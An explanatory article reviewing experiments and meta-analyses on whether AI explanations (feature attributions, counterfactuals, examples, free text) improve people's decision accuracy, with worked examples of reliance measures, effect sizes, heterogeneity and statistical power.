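# Do AI explanations help people make better decisions? Why study results differ by measure, user and format

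## What the studies compare and what they measure

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to tell people why a model gave its answer. AI models now advise people on whether to grant a loan, how to read a medical image or how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and many of these models reach their answers in ways that users cannot follow. Developers add explanations hoping to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Across many experiments, explanations add little on average to the accuracy of people's decisions, but individual studies report gains, no change and losses. Some of this disagreement arises because researchers who ask the same question often compare different groups and measure different things.

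### One participant in a loan trial

For *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) recruited 288 people online to accept or reject loan applications from a public dataset. The AI adviser was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right on about 83% of the cases held back for testing.

Participants in the group that saw feature attributions first answered some questions about themselves. They then saw the first application, which listed eleven facts about the applicant, including income, loan amount and credit history. The screen also showed the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its accuracy on past cases (83%). A bar chart had one bar for each fact, green if the fact counted towards acceptance and purple if it counted towards rejection, with longer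 bars for larger contributions. After participants made their decision, the screen showed the right answer.

After eight practice loans, she gets eight more, this time without being shown the right answers, and earns £0.12 for each one she gets right. She also rates how hard each decision was. The AI is wrong on three of these eight, far more often than its stated accuracy would lead her to expect. Cau and Spano chose these cases to see whether people would follow bad advice. At the end, she rates how easy the explanations were to understand. The study takes about 18 minutes.

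### The three conditions

In the same trial, one group saw only the eleven facts (the unaided condition). Another also saw the AI's recommendation, confidence and accuracy, but no chart (the advice-only condition). The woman with the bar chart was in an explained-advice condition, and three further groups got other kinds of explanation.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used the same three conditions in a simpler design. It had two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting whether a person had a high income, with 50 people in each condition for each task. Each participant made 10 practice and 50 test decisions.

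A study can isolate the effect of an explanation only by comparing people who get the AI's advice alone with people who get the advice and an explanation. Suppose people get 60% of loan decisions right unaided, 70% with the AI's advice, and 71% with the advice and an explanation. A researcher who compared only the first and third groups would find an 11-point gain and might well credit the explanation, although 10 of those points came from the advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, makes the same point about his own meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), noting that a comparison with no support measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation using the right comparison, as the average difference in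 accuracy between people who have the explanation and people who do not.

That difference isolates the effect of the explanations only if the rest of the screen stays the same. Cau and Spano showed the AI's confidence to the advice-only group too. If they had shown it only beside the explanations, nobody could tell whether the confidence or the explanations had changed people's decisions. Some researchers also test whether the content of an explanation matters. In one of the experiments that *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses, people had to spot deceptive texts, and one group saw randomly chosen words highlighted. This comes close to a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but gives no new information. If random highlights help as much as real ones, the benefit doesn't come from the content of the real ones.

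Papers use the word "control" for different groups. In Alufaisan and colleagues (2020), the control group has no AI at all. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), the control group receives the AI's advice without the explanation. "Better than control" is therefore a claim about the whole AI system in the 2020 paper and about explanations in the 2025 one.

### The same refusal, explained four ways

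Imagine an applicant with a modest income and no credit history who asks for a large loan, and an AI that recommends rejection.

A feature attribution marks which facts counted for and against that answer. The longest purple bar might be for the missing credit history, a shorter purple one for the loan amount, and a small green one for a steady job. Cau and Spano computed their bars with SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory. SHAP takes the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant and divides it among the eleven facts. Each fact's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the facts could enter the calculation. For text, the equivalent is usually a heatmap over the words.

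An example-based explanation shows similar past cases alongside the one being decided. In the loan trial, it showed the three closest applications in the training data, highlighted the values that differed, and gave the AI's prediction for each application. Those predictions are evidence about how the model behaves. A designer could instead show whether the earlier applicants repaid, which would look similar on screen but provide evidence about loans.

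A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would have reversed the AI's answer. For example, a rejected applicant would have got the loan with a credit history, or by asking for half the sum. Cau and Spano showed three such altered applications at a time. They also tested rule-based explanations, such as "reject if the applicant has no credit history and the loan is above a certain size", and gave figures for how reliably the rule predicts the AI's answer and how many cases it covers. Haag groups these rules with counterfactuals, as their logical opposite, because they show the user which changes would leave the answer the same. Other researchers treat them as a separate type, so a pooled figure for "counterfactual explanations" depends partly on whether it includes rules.

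A free-text explanation gives the reasons in sentences, such as "The applicant has no record of repaying debt, and the loan is large for their income." He and colleagues built one version with GPT-4, a large language model. The participant typed a question, and the language model picked one of five explanation methods, ran it on the loan model and wrote up the result in prose. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also compares explanations written by a language model with other forms of support. A language model can also write a rationale without using an explanation method, but the text may then not match how the AI reached its answer.

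### Accuracy and reliance

Accuracy is the share of a person's decisions that are correct. In the loan trial, a decision is correct if it matches the outcome recorded in the dataset. The more decisions each person makes, the more finely a trial can measure their accuracy. One changed answer moves a person's score by 12.5 percentage points with eight loans, but by two points with the 50 decisions in the 2020 experiment.

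Reliance means acting on the AI's advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers measure these in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measure appropriate reliance by what people do. In 20 of them, participants decided twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice.

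A hypothetical participant shows how much the choice of measure matters. She judges eight loans in this two-step way, and the AI is wrong on three of them. On one of those three, she makes the same mistake on her own and sticks with it. On the other two, she starts out right, but switches to the AI's wrong answer on one and keeps her own answer on the other. Of the five loans where the AI is right, she agrees from the start on three. She starts out wrong on the other two, then switches to the AI's answer on one and keeps her wrong answer on the other.

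| Measure | What the researcher counts | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final decisions, out of all decisions | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's, out of all decisions | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer, out of initial disagreements | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Overreliance, by final decision | Wrong advice followed, out of all wrong advice | 2 of 3 (67%) |
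| Overreliance, by changed decision | Right first decisions changed to wrong ones, out of initial disagreements | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Underreliance, by final decision | Right advice rejected, out of all right advice | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, out of cases where only the AI was right at first | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Own right answer kept, out of cases where only she was right at first | 1 of 2 (50%) |

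Her overreliance can be correctly measured as either 67% or 25%. The difference comes mostly from the loan on which she and the AI independently made the same mistake, and from the researchers' different denominators.

Raees and Papangelis sort the papers into three groups. Ten papers take the traditional view and measure only whether the final decision follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Ten take the appropriateness view, which counts only the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, because the advice can only have changed something in those cases. Two take the dominance view and measure whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. The terms for the same behavior also differ. When someone starts out wrong, receives right advice and switches, this is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view and "beneficial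 over-reliance" in the dominance view.

The appropriateness view seems to measure the effect of advice better, but it needs a first decision from everyone, which may make people more attached to their own answer than if they had seen the advice from the start. It also uses little of the data, since half of the woman's eight loans drop out and each relative score is based on only two decisions. Cau and Spano, who did not ask for a first decision, define reliance as plain agreement with the AI. Alufaisan and colleagues did not ask for one either, but they separate agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice. These 22 papers are among the more careful in the field, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

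### Time, trust, satisfaction and understanding

Decision time is the simplest of the other measures. The software logs how long each decision, or the whole session, takes. Many researchers also ask participants how hard the task felt, as Cau and Spano did with a single seven-point question.

Trust is a user's belief that the AI can be depended on, as reported in a questionnaire. In one study, He and colleagues used three sets of questions from an established survey on trust in automation. One covers whether the system seems reliable and competent, another whether it seems understandable and predictable, and the third covers trust in general. Each set has its own score, an average on a five-point scale, so an explanation can raise one score without changing the others. Some papers also use "trust" to mean how often people agree with the AI, but this is reliance, since a person can agree with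 a system she distrusts because she has no better information.

Satisfaction is how content people say they are with the explanation or the system, again on rating scales. Researchers often also ask about related qualities, such as whether the explanation was clear, complete or useful.

Studies measure understanding by asking people whether they understood an explanation or by testing them on it. Cau and Spano asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that the explanation "was easy to understand". A study by He and colleagues used both methods. For the test, participants named the three facts that mattered most to their decision, and the researchers scored that list against the SHAP ranking of what mattered most to the model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a quiz in which people study charts for two sample credit applicants, then answer questions about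 two new ones, including whether the chart holds enough information to answer at all. In another common test, people predict the model's output for a new case. Haag left studies of this last kind out of his meta-analysis, which is reasonable because someone can be good at predicting a model's answers but poor at noticing which of them are wrong.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies with users. Most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance, but there are competing definitions and no agreed common framework. When a study reports that an explanation helped, it can mean any of these outcomes.

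### Different people or the same people

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition, and the researcher compares groups of different people. In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through several conditions, and the researcher compares that person's results across them. This removes differences between people from the result, so the researcher needs fewer participants. Many trials combine the two designs. For example, Cau and Spano gave each participant one kind of explanation but showed everyone both right and wrong advice.

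When one person sees several conditions, the effects of one can carry over to the next. *Trust in Transparency* (2025) describes a loan study in which people used the system ten times, with the type of explanation changing between uses: none, a simple list of important features, a more detailed account, or an interactive one. Someone who learns from a feature list that the model relies on credit amount still knows this when she makes her next decision without an explanation. Her "no explanation" round then includes some of the explanation's benefit, which shrinks the measured difference. Fatigue and practice carry over too. Shuffling the order spreads these effects across conditions but doesn't remove them. For this reason, Haag excluded experiments in which the same people saw more than one support condition.

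### Putting many trials on one scale

A three-point gain in accuracy is a larger effect when people's scores vary little than when they vary widely, so researchers compare trials using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Suppose 50 people with explanations average 68% correct, 50 people with advice alone average 65%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 12 points. Dividing 3 by 12 gives 0.25, which the correction reduces to 0.248. With ten people in each group, the correction would reduce it to 0.24.

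Interpreting a value of g requires knowing which groups it compares. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, computes g for people with AI against people alone, and separately against whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. A positive value in the second comparison is called complementary performance, or synergy, and is much harder to achieve than a positive value in the first.

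Even with 50 people in each group, g has a standard error of about 0.2, so a single trial estimates the effect imprecisely. A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes most methods for doing this as variations on a weighted average. Each trial's weight is usually one divided by the variance of its estimate, so more precise trials count for more. A fixed-effect model assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect. That is hard to believe when the trials test explanations as different as loan charts and word heatmaps, and meta-analysts in this field instead use a random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ between trials and estimates the average of those effects.

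Take three invented trials of equal size, 50 people a group, with g values of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1. The variance of each estimate is about 0.04 and their average is 0.2. To see whether they differ by more than chance, square each trial's distance from the average (0.16, 0.01 and 0.09), divide by 0.04 and add up. The total, known as Q, is 6.5. If chance were the only source of difference, Q would on average equal the number of trials minus one, which is 2. I² is the excess as a share of the total:

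I² = (Q − 2) / Q = (6.5 − 2) / 6.5 ≈ 69%

Sampling error therefore doesn't account for about 69% of the variation between these results. The random-effects model estimates the variance of the true effects at 0.09 and adds it to each trial's sampling variance of 0.04. The pooled average stays at 0.2, but its standard error grows from 0.12 to 0.21, because trials that disagree are a weaker guide to what another trial would find. The added variance also makes the trials' weights more equal. A trial with 1,000 people per group would get 20 times the weight of one of these under the fixed-effect model, but only about 1.4 times under the random-effects model.

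Several results from one experiment need extra care because they can share the same chance error. Cau and Spano compared four groups that received explained advice with a single group that received only advice. If the advice-only group happened to perform poorly, all four explanations would look good. To account for such overlap, Haag divides the size of a shared comparison group by the number of comparisons that use it. *AutoAnalysis* uses a three-level model that separates variation within an experiment from variation between experiments.

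Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, stress that I² measures the differences between effects relative to sampling error, not their absolute size. If the three g values above stayed the same but each group grew from 50 people to 200, I² would rise from 69% to 92%. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a fixed cut-off for "high" heterogeneity, such as 50%, has no theoretical justification. To judge how much the effect itself varies, readers need the standard deviation of the true effects, which in the 50-person example is 0.3, larger than the average effect of 0.2.

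## The average effect of explanations on decision accuracy

When people see an explanation with an AI's advice, they make, on average, about one more correct decision in a hundred than with the advice alone. The advice itself adds several times as many. One early experiment found this pattern, and later meta-analyses estimated it more reliably.

### One experiment with all three groups

Alufaisan and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2020 and published it in 2021. On the income task, participants averaged 64% correct unaided, 70% with the AI's advice, and 73% with the advice and an explanation, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). Each explanation was a rule built from a few details about the person whose income was being predicted.

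Both groups with AI clearly did better than the unaided group. The three-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.28; if explanations had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in 28% of such experiments). Without the advice-only group, the explanation group's nine-point gain over the unaided group would have seemed to come entirely from the explanation, an inference that Alufaisan and colleagues call "reasonable but flawed".

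In the reoffending task, even the advice made no detectable difference to accuracy. The AI was right on about 69% of these cases, compared with 84% of the income cases, and unaided people already got 64% right, so the advice had much less room to improve accuracy. Across both tasks, the best predictor of a participant's accuracy was how accurate the AI was on the cases that participant drew.

"No detectable effect" is a weaker claim than "no effect". Alufaisan and colleagues argue that their experiment was large enough, which is fair for medium-sized effects, since they chose a sample size that gave them a better than 80% chance of detecting one. But the 95% interval around the income result runs from a g of about −0.1 to 0.7, so the result is consistent with anything from a small loss to a substantial gain. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group, rather than the 50 in this one,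 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.09, the average that Haag later estimated.

### The first pooled estimate

Schemmer and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2022 and found nine articles with usable data. Six of them had both a group that received only AI advice and a group that also received explanations, which gave 11 comparisons. The table shows one comparison from each of these six articles.

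| Task | People with explanations | Correct, advice only | Correct, explained advice | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an insulin dose | 15 | 65% | 73% | 1.36 |
| Judging the fat content of a meal | 65 | 68% | 74% | 0.50 |
| Predicting income, with a rule | 50 | 70% | 73% | 0.28 |
| Naming a dog's breed | 152 | 79.9% | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Spotting toxic comments | 80 | 52.5% | 51.8% | −0.09 |
| Predicting income, with feature attribution | 9 | 70% | 65.5% | −0.49 |

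The gains were similar in the insulin and meal experiments, at eight and six percentage points, but g is nearly three times as large for insulin because people's scores varied less there. The biggest gain and the biggest loss in the table both come from very small groups.

The average effect over all 11 comparisons was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Schemmer and colleagues also give a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74, the range in which the true effect in another study of this kind would probably fall. On the evidence of 2022, adding explanations to a new system could do anything from clearly reducing decision accuracy to clearly improving it.

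One of the 11 entries looks doubtful. For the reoffending task, Schemmer and colleagues record the explanation as lowering accuracy by about four points (g = −0.55), with an interval that excludes zero. Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant difference between any two groups in that task, with every p-value above 0.75. These results are hard to reconcile, even allowing for Alufaisan and colleagues' stricter test. Because the pool is so small, setting this one entry to zero without changing the weights would raise the average from 0.07 to about 0.14.

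Schemmer and colleagues also counted the AI's confidence score as a kind of explanation. In the dog-breed experiment, the "explanation" was only a statement of how certain the AI was. This is defensible, but it means their average partly measures whether people decide better when they know how sure the AI is, which is a separate question.

The comparison with unaided people gave a much larger average effect of 0.59. The effect was 0.72 for text and 0.01 for tables of facts. Because the unaided people had neither AI advice nor explanations, this difference could just as well come from the advice as from the explanations.

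### Haag's 33 studies

In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2024) pooled 14 papers and estimated the effect of explanations, compared with advice alone, at 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. His 2026 meta-analysis covers 33 studies from 27 papers. The estimate is still 0.09, but the interval is narrower, from 0.01 to 0.16.

Haag selected those 27 papers from 235 that tested feature attributions, counterfactuals or example-based explanations on people and measured how well they did the task. Each study had to include a comparison group that worked unaided or with AI advice alone, and use different people in each condition. The outcome had to be the share of correct decisions, with each decision scored as right or wrong, and the paper had to give enough information to calculate the standard deviation. Participants also had to see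 the explanation while deciding, and judge the case itself rather than predict the model's output.

These rules removed 208 papers, most often because the paper had no suitable comparison group (82 cases). A large part of the research on how explanations affect performance therefore cannot show whether people do better with explanations than with AI advice alone, or even whether they do better with the whole system than with no help.

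| Comparison | Comparisons pooled | Participants | Average g | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against unaided | 38 | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Explained advice against advice only | 68 | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

The two averages come from partly different experiments, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of how much the advice contributes. Still, the advice clearly accounts for most of the total effect.

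Converting g into percentage points requires an assumption about how much people's scores vary. Schemmer and colleagues list standard deviations from about 5 to 17 points, including 10.6 for the income task. If the standard deviation is 10 points, explanations add 0.9 of a percentage point, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.6, and explained advice as a whole adds 5.2 points over no help. Across the listed range of standard deviations, the average gain from explanations is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points.

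A gain of 0.9 percentage points amounts to less than half an additional correct decision for someone making 50. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. In a system that handles hundreds of thousands of cases a year, a gain this size could still be worth having, provided that it held up outside the laboratory and the explanations were cheap to produce and quick to read.

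Haag's advice-only baseline, unlike Schemmer and colleagues', includes advice shown with a confidence score. In experiments that showed the score to both groups, his comparison isolates the effect of adding an explanation. But the baseline combines people who saw only a recommendation with people who also saw how confident the AI was, and the second group may be harder to outperform. Haag names this as a possible source of variation in his results.

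### Do weaker studies report larger gains?

A pooled average is less reliable if the experiments in it are biased. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with RoB 2, a tool that Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, developed for randomised trials. It covers five sources of bias: how a trial assigns people to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. He rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk.

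The problems in these studies were mostly with how researchers assigned participants to groups and dropped some of them afterwards. Suppose a researcher assigns people at random, then removes those who seem careless. If a long explanation makes careless people easier to spot, the researcher will remove more of them from the group that saw explanations than from the group that saw only the AI's advice. The explanation group's average accuracy then rises even if the explanation helped nobody.

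For explained advice against advice only, Haag reports these averages:

| Risk of bias | Average g | 95% interval | p-value | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | below 0.01 | 2.8 |

The p-value and confidence interval in the middle row are inconsistent. The reported p-value is 0.02, but the 95% interval includes zero, which implies a p-value of about 0.13. If the reported p-value is right, the interval should run from about 0.02 to 0.20. Haag describes the result as statistically significant, but that holds only if the interval is the mistake, and we can't tell from the paper which figure is wrong. It is safer to conclude that the studies with some concerns do not establish an effect by themselves.

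The high-risk studies differ from the others. Haag's test for a difference between the three groups gives p = 0.02, and he concludes that the overall average of 0.09 is probably too high. Leaving out the four high-risk studies lowers it to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15, p = 0.06). In percentage points, with the same assumed standard deviation, the effect drops from 0.9 to 0.7. It is then no longer statistically significant, but this doesn't mean it has disappeared, because the estimate was already small and has barely changed.

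There are reasons to be cautious about the steady rise from 0.05 to 0.28. In Haag's 2024 version, the three averages were 0.07, −0.02 and 0.38, so the only consistent finding is that high-risk studies report larger effects. When he compares explained advice with no help, the order reverses, with low-risk studies averaging 0.62 and those with some concerns 0.37, although this difference could be due to chance. If poor methods inflated every result, the weaker studies should show larger effects in this comparison too.

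Haag also applies the low-risk label more generously than the standard tool would allow. He gives it to studies whose only fault is lacking an analysis plan written in advance, since few researchers in this field publish one. Without such a plan, readers cannot check whether a researcher tried several analyses and reported the best. Haag did run Egger's test, which checks whether small studies tend to report larger effects, as would happen if small studies that found little effect stayed unpublished. He found no such pattern.

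### When the comparison is with the better of the two

People can make better decisions with an AI's advice and still do worse than the AI alone. In Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, people who received advice with explanations scored about 11 points below the AI. Only one of the 100 participants who saw the AI's advice was more accurate than the AI on the same cases.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The researchers calculated 370 effect sizes from these results, each comparing the combination with whichever did better alone.

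The average was −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so combinations did worse on average than the better of the two. Against people alone, the average was 0.64 in favour of the combination. (Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in this second figure, so it may be too high, but none in the first.)

The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, by an average g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. In sorting pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69%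 accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

Results also varied by type of task. On decision tasks, humans and AI together averaged 0.27 below the better of the two alone. On tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, they averaged 0.19 above it, but only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from such tasks, and the gain might be due to chance.

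Explanations made no significant difference. The average effect size was −0.25 across the 142 comparisons where people saw an explanation and −0.21 across the 228 where they did not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might "de-emphasize this line of inquiry" and study the division of labour between people and AI instead.

That comparison is a weaker test of explanations than Haag's. It compares experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, and these can differ in many other ways. Researchers who add explanations may choose harder tasks, more accurate AI models or less expert participants, and any of these could hide a benefit or create a false one. Haag compares groups within the same experiment, where participants are randomly assigned to see the explanation or not, and the task and the AI stay the same.

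The comparison is also too imprecise to contradict him. The intervals for the two averages, −0.43 to −0.06 and −0.41 to −0.01, are each about 0.4 wide, so a true benefit of 0.09 would be impossible to detect.

Explanations can improve decisions even when the average effect is negative compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. Suppose people get 70% right with advice alone and 71% with an explanation, while the AI alone gets 80%. The explanation has helped by one point, but both groups fall short of the AI, so both contribute a negative effect to Vaccaro and colleagues' average. A single average for all explanations can also hide opposite effects under different conditions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the same 74 papers by whether participants received feedback.

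### What lies outside the average

Haag excluded 47 papers because of their design, mainly because the same people went through several conditions. Leaving out such experiments keeps carry-over effects out of the average, which makes it easier to interpret, but these experiments are also the best able to detect a small difference.

Haag's average leaves out another 37 papers that did not measure accuracy on decisions with a right and a wrong answer, so it doesn't cover tasks such as estimating a house price or ranking job candidates. An explanation can improve a price estimate without making it exactly right, and a right-or-wrong score would miss that improvement.

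He also left out 19 papers in which people didn't see explanations during the task, for example because they saw them only after deciding. Some of these tested whether explanations teach people to make better decisions on later cases. Explanations could do this even if their average effect on immediate accuracy were zero.

Haag's analysis also mostly excludes free-text explanations, because he included only feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations. He found no significant difference between those three types, but we can't infer from this how an explanation written by a language model would compare. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, so their analysis also includes little work on recent language models.

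The average covers only accuracy, not decision time, mental effort, confidence, trust, or how well people's trust matches the AI's actual reliability. Haag also could not test whether the result depends on the AI's accuracy, the correctness of the explanations, or users' knowledge of AI, because most papers did not report the necessary measures or varied too little in them.

### The case for giving up on current methods

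Some researchers think better explanations are not a sufficient response to results like these. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact. Their argument covers complex systems such as deep neural networks and large language models, but not models simple enough for people to follow directly. They accept that explanation tools help developers find faults.

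Afroogh and colleagues' main argument is conceptual. A faithful account of how a large model reached its answer would be too detailed for users to follow. A short account that users can follow must leave out or distort most of what the model did, and it may give them a false sense of understanding. If an account were both complete and easy to follow, the model would no longer be opaque and would not need a separate explanation. They conclude that more research on the same methods cannot remove this conflict between faithfulness and ease of understanding.

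Defenders of explanations can reply that even an incomplete explanation can be useful. For example, a loan officer who learns that the AI gave great weight to an applicant's missing credit history may know that the applicant has just moved from abroad. The officer could then have enough reason to reject the AI's advice, even while knowing little about the rest of its calculation. Only experiments can settle whether explanations often help in this way.

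Afroogh and colleagues also cite experimental evidence, including a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. When a biased AI gave them advice with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That is a serious failure, because explanations are meant to expose bad advice. But to show that the explanations caused the fall, we would need to know how accurate clinicians were when they received the same biased advice without explanations.

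Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanations for users with certification by experts, who would test AI systems against established knowledge and real outcomes and certify those that perform well. They compare this with the use of paracetamol. Doctors don't fully understand how the drug works, but they have used it safely for decades because clinical testing showed that it does. Afroogh and colleagues also propose adapting systems to particular groups of users, and studying what happens inside models as a separate scientific task.

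The comparison with medicine is limited because a loan officer could learn from certification that an AI is right in 84% of cases, but not whether it is right about the case in front of her. Explanations are supposed to help her judge that, but Haag's average suggests that they seldom help enough to change many decisions.

The pooled results support part of the case for a change of direction. A developer who adds a common type of explanation to an AI adviser should not expect a noticeable rise in accuracy without testing for it. The results give less support to the claim that explanations generally backfire. Even without the high-risk studies, the lower end of Haag's interval is −0.01, a loss of a tenth of a percentage point under the same assumption as before. Explanations may well do harm in particular settings, but the average effect in the classification experiments pooled so far is not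 a meaningful loss.

An average effect near zero also doesn't mean that every explanation method fails. In a manufacturing experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), the median error rate with explained advice was one fifth of the rate with unexplained advice. The average across studies can still be near zero if other studies found no effect or a loss of accuracy. Abandoning explanations everywhere would then lose a large benefit in some settings to avoid wasted effort in others.

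The meta-analyses compare explained advice with unexplained advice or no advice, or combinations of people and AI with either alone. None compares explained advice with the proposed replacement, advice from a system that experts have certified, so the small average gain from explanations is no evidence that certification would do better.

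## How to tell a real difference between results from chance

When one experiment finds that explanations make people more accurate and another finds that they don't, differences in users, tasks or explanations could be the reason. But the average effect is so small, and most experiments have so few participants, that results would often conflict by chance even if explanations helped everyone equally.

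### How a small effect produces mixed results

Suppose every explanation in every experiment improves accuracy by exactly 0.09 standard deviations (g = 0.09), Haag's average for explained advice compared with advice alone. A researcher compares n people who get explained advice with n people who get only advice. Her estimate of g will differ from 0.09 by chance, with a standard error of about √(2/n). At the usual 5% level, her result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

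The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a true effect of a given size. A guide from Wharton (2021) gives 80% as a common benchmark. For 80% of estimates to clear the 1.96 line, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors above that line, or 2.80 from zero:

0.09 = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.80 / 0.09)² ≈ 1,940

She therefore needs about 1,940 people in each group. With only 100 in each, the standard error is 0.14, and her estimate must reach 0.28, three times the true effect, to count as significant. Her estimate will be that large about one time in ten.

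If 100 researchers each ran this experiment, about 90 would report no significant difference, nine a significant gain and perhaps one a significant loss. In about 26 of the experiments, the group with explanations would score lower than the group without them. The nine significant gains would average 0.34 standard deviations, nearly four times the true effect of 0.09. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those nine papers would report gains of around 3.4 points when the real gain is 0.9. Readers might then look for what made those nine explanations so good, even though the results differed from the others only by chance.

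Many real experiments are smaller than this. Haag's 68 comparisons average about 113 people each, or 57 per group if the groups are equal. At that size, if the true effect were 0.09 in every comparison, about 21 of the 68 results would be negative and only about five would be statistically significant.

### How far the accuracy results really disagree

The results in Haag's data vary more than chance alone would explain. Q measures their total disagreement and is used to calculate I². If chance were the only cause, Q would be about 67. It is 133, which gives the I² of 50%.

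Haag then found five results that were more than two standard deviations from the average. Those five, 7% of the results, contribute about 45% of Q. Without them, I² falls from 50% to 15%, while the average effect barely changes, from 0.09 to 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.16). Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions cause most of the disagreement. In the comparison with unaided people, however, removing the three most unusual results lowers I² only from 86% to 84%, so the disagreement there is spread across the whole set.

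Whether explanations ever affect accuracy much depends heavily on the five results. With them included, a rough calculation that treats all the comparisons as equal in size puts 95% of the true effects between about −0.3 and 0.5. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, that range runs from a loss of three points to a gain of five. Without the five results, the range is about −0.1 to 0.3, or from a loss of one point to a gain of three.

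Removing Haag's five extreme results gives only weak evidence that the other studies agree, because taking out extreme results always makes the rest look more alike. Among 68 results that follow a bell curve, about three would lie more than two standard deviations from the average. Removing those alone would lower an I² of 50% to about 35%. Haag's I² fell further, so some of the five results probably are unusual, but removing extreme results would have caused part of the drop even if none were.

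Cochrane advises against excluding studies because of their results. A reviewer can remove an outlier with more confidence if there is an obvious reason for its unusual result, but almost every study has some distinctive feature, so it is easy to find a reason after seeing the results. Haag suggests that the five outliers differ in context but doesn't name a feature they share. They might contain errors, or they might come from the settings where explanations matter most, and removing them would then discard the most useful evidence.

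Poor quality is a better reason to exclude a study because a reviewer can judge it without looking at the results. When Haag left out the studies at high risk of bias, I² stayed at 53%, so poor methods don't seem to explain the disagreement. The average is steadier than the spread, staying between 0.08 and 0.10 whichever single study he left out.

### When one format is significant and another is not

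Haag also split the comparisons with unexplained advice by type of explanation:

| Explanation type | Average g | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | below 0.01 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | 0.83 |

Each p-value only compares one type's effect with zero. Haag's test for a difference between the three types gives p = 0.49, which means that differences at least this large would appear about half the time if all three were equally good. These results therefore don't show that feature attributions work and the other two types don't.

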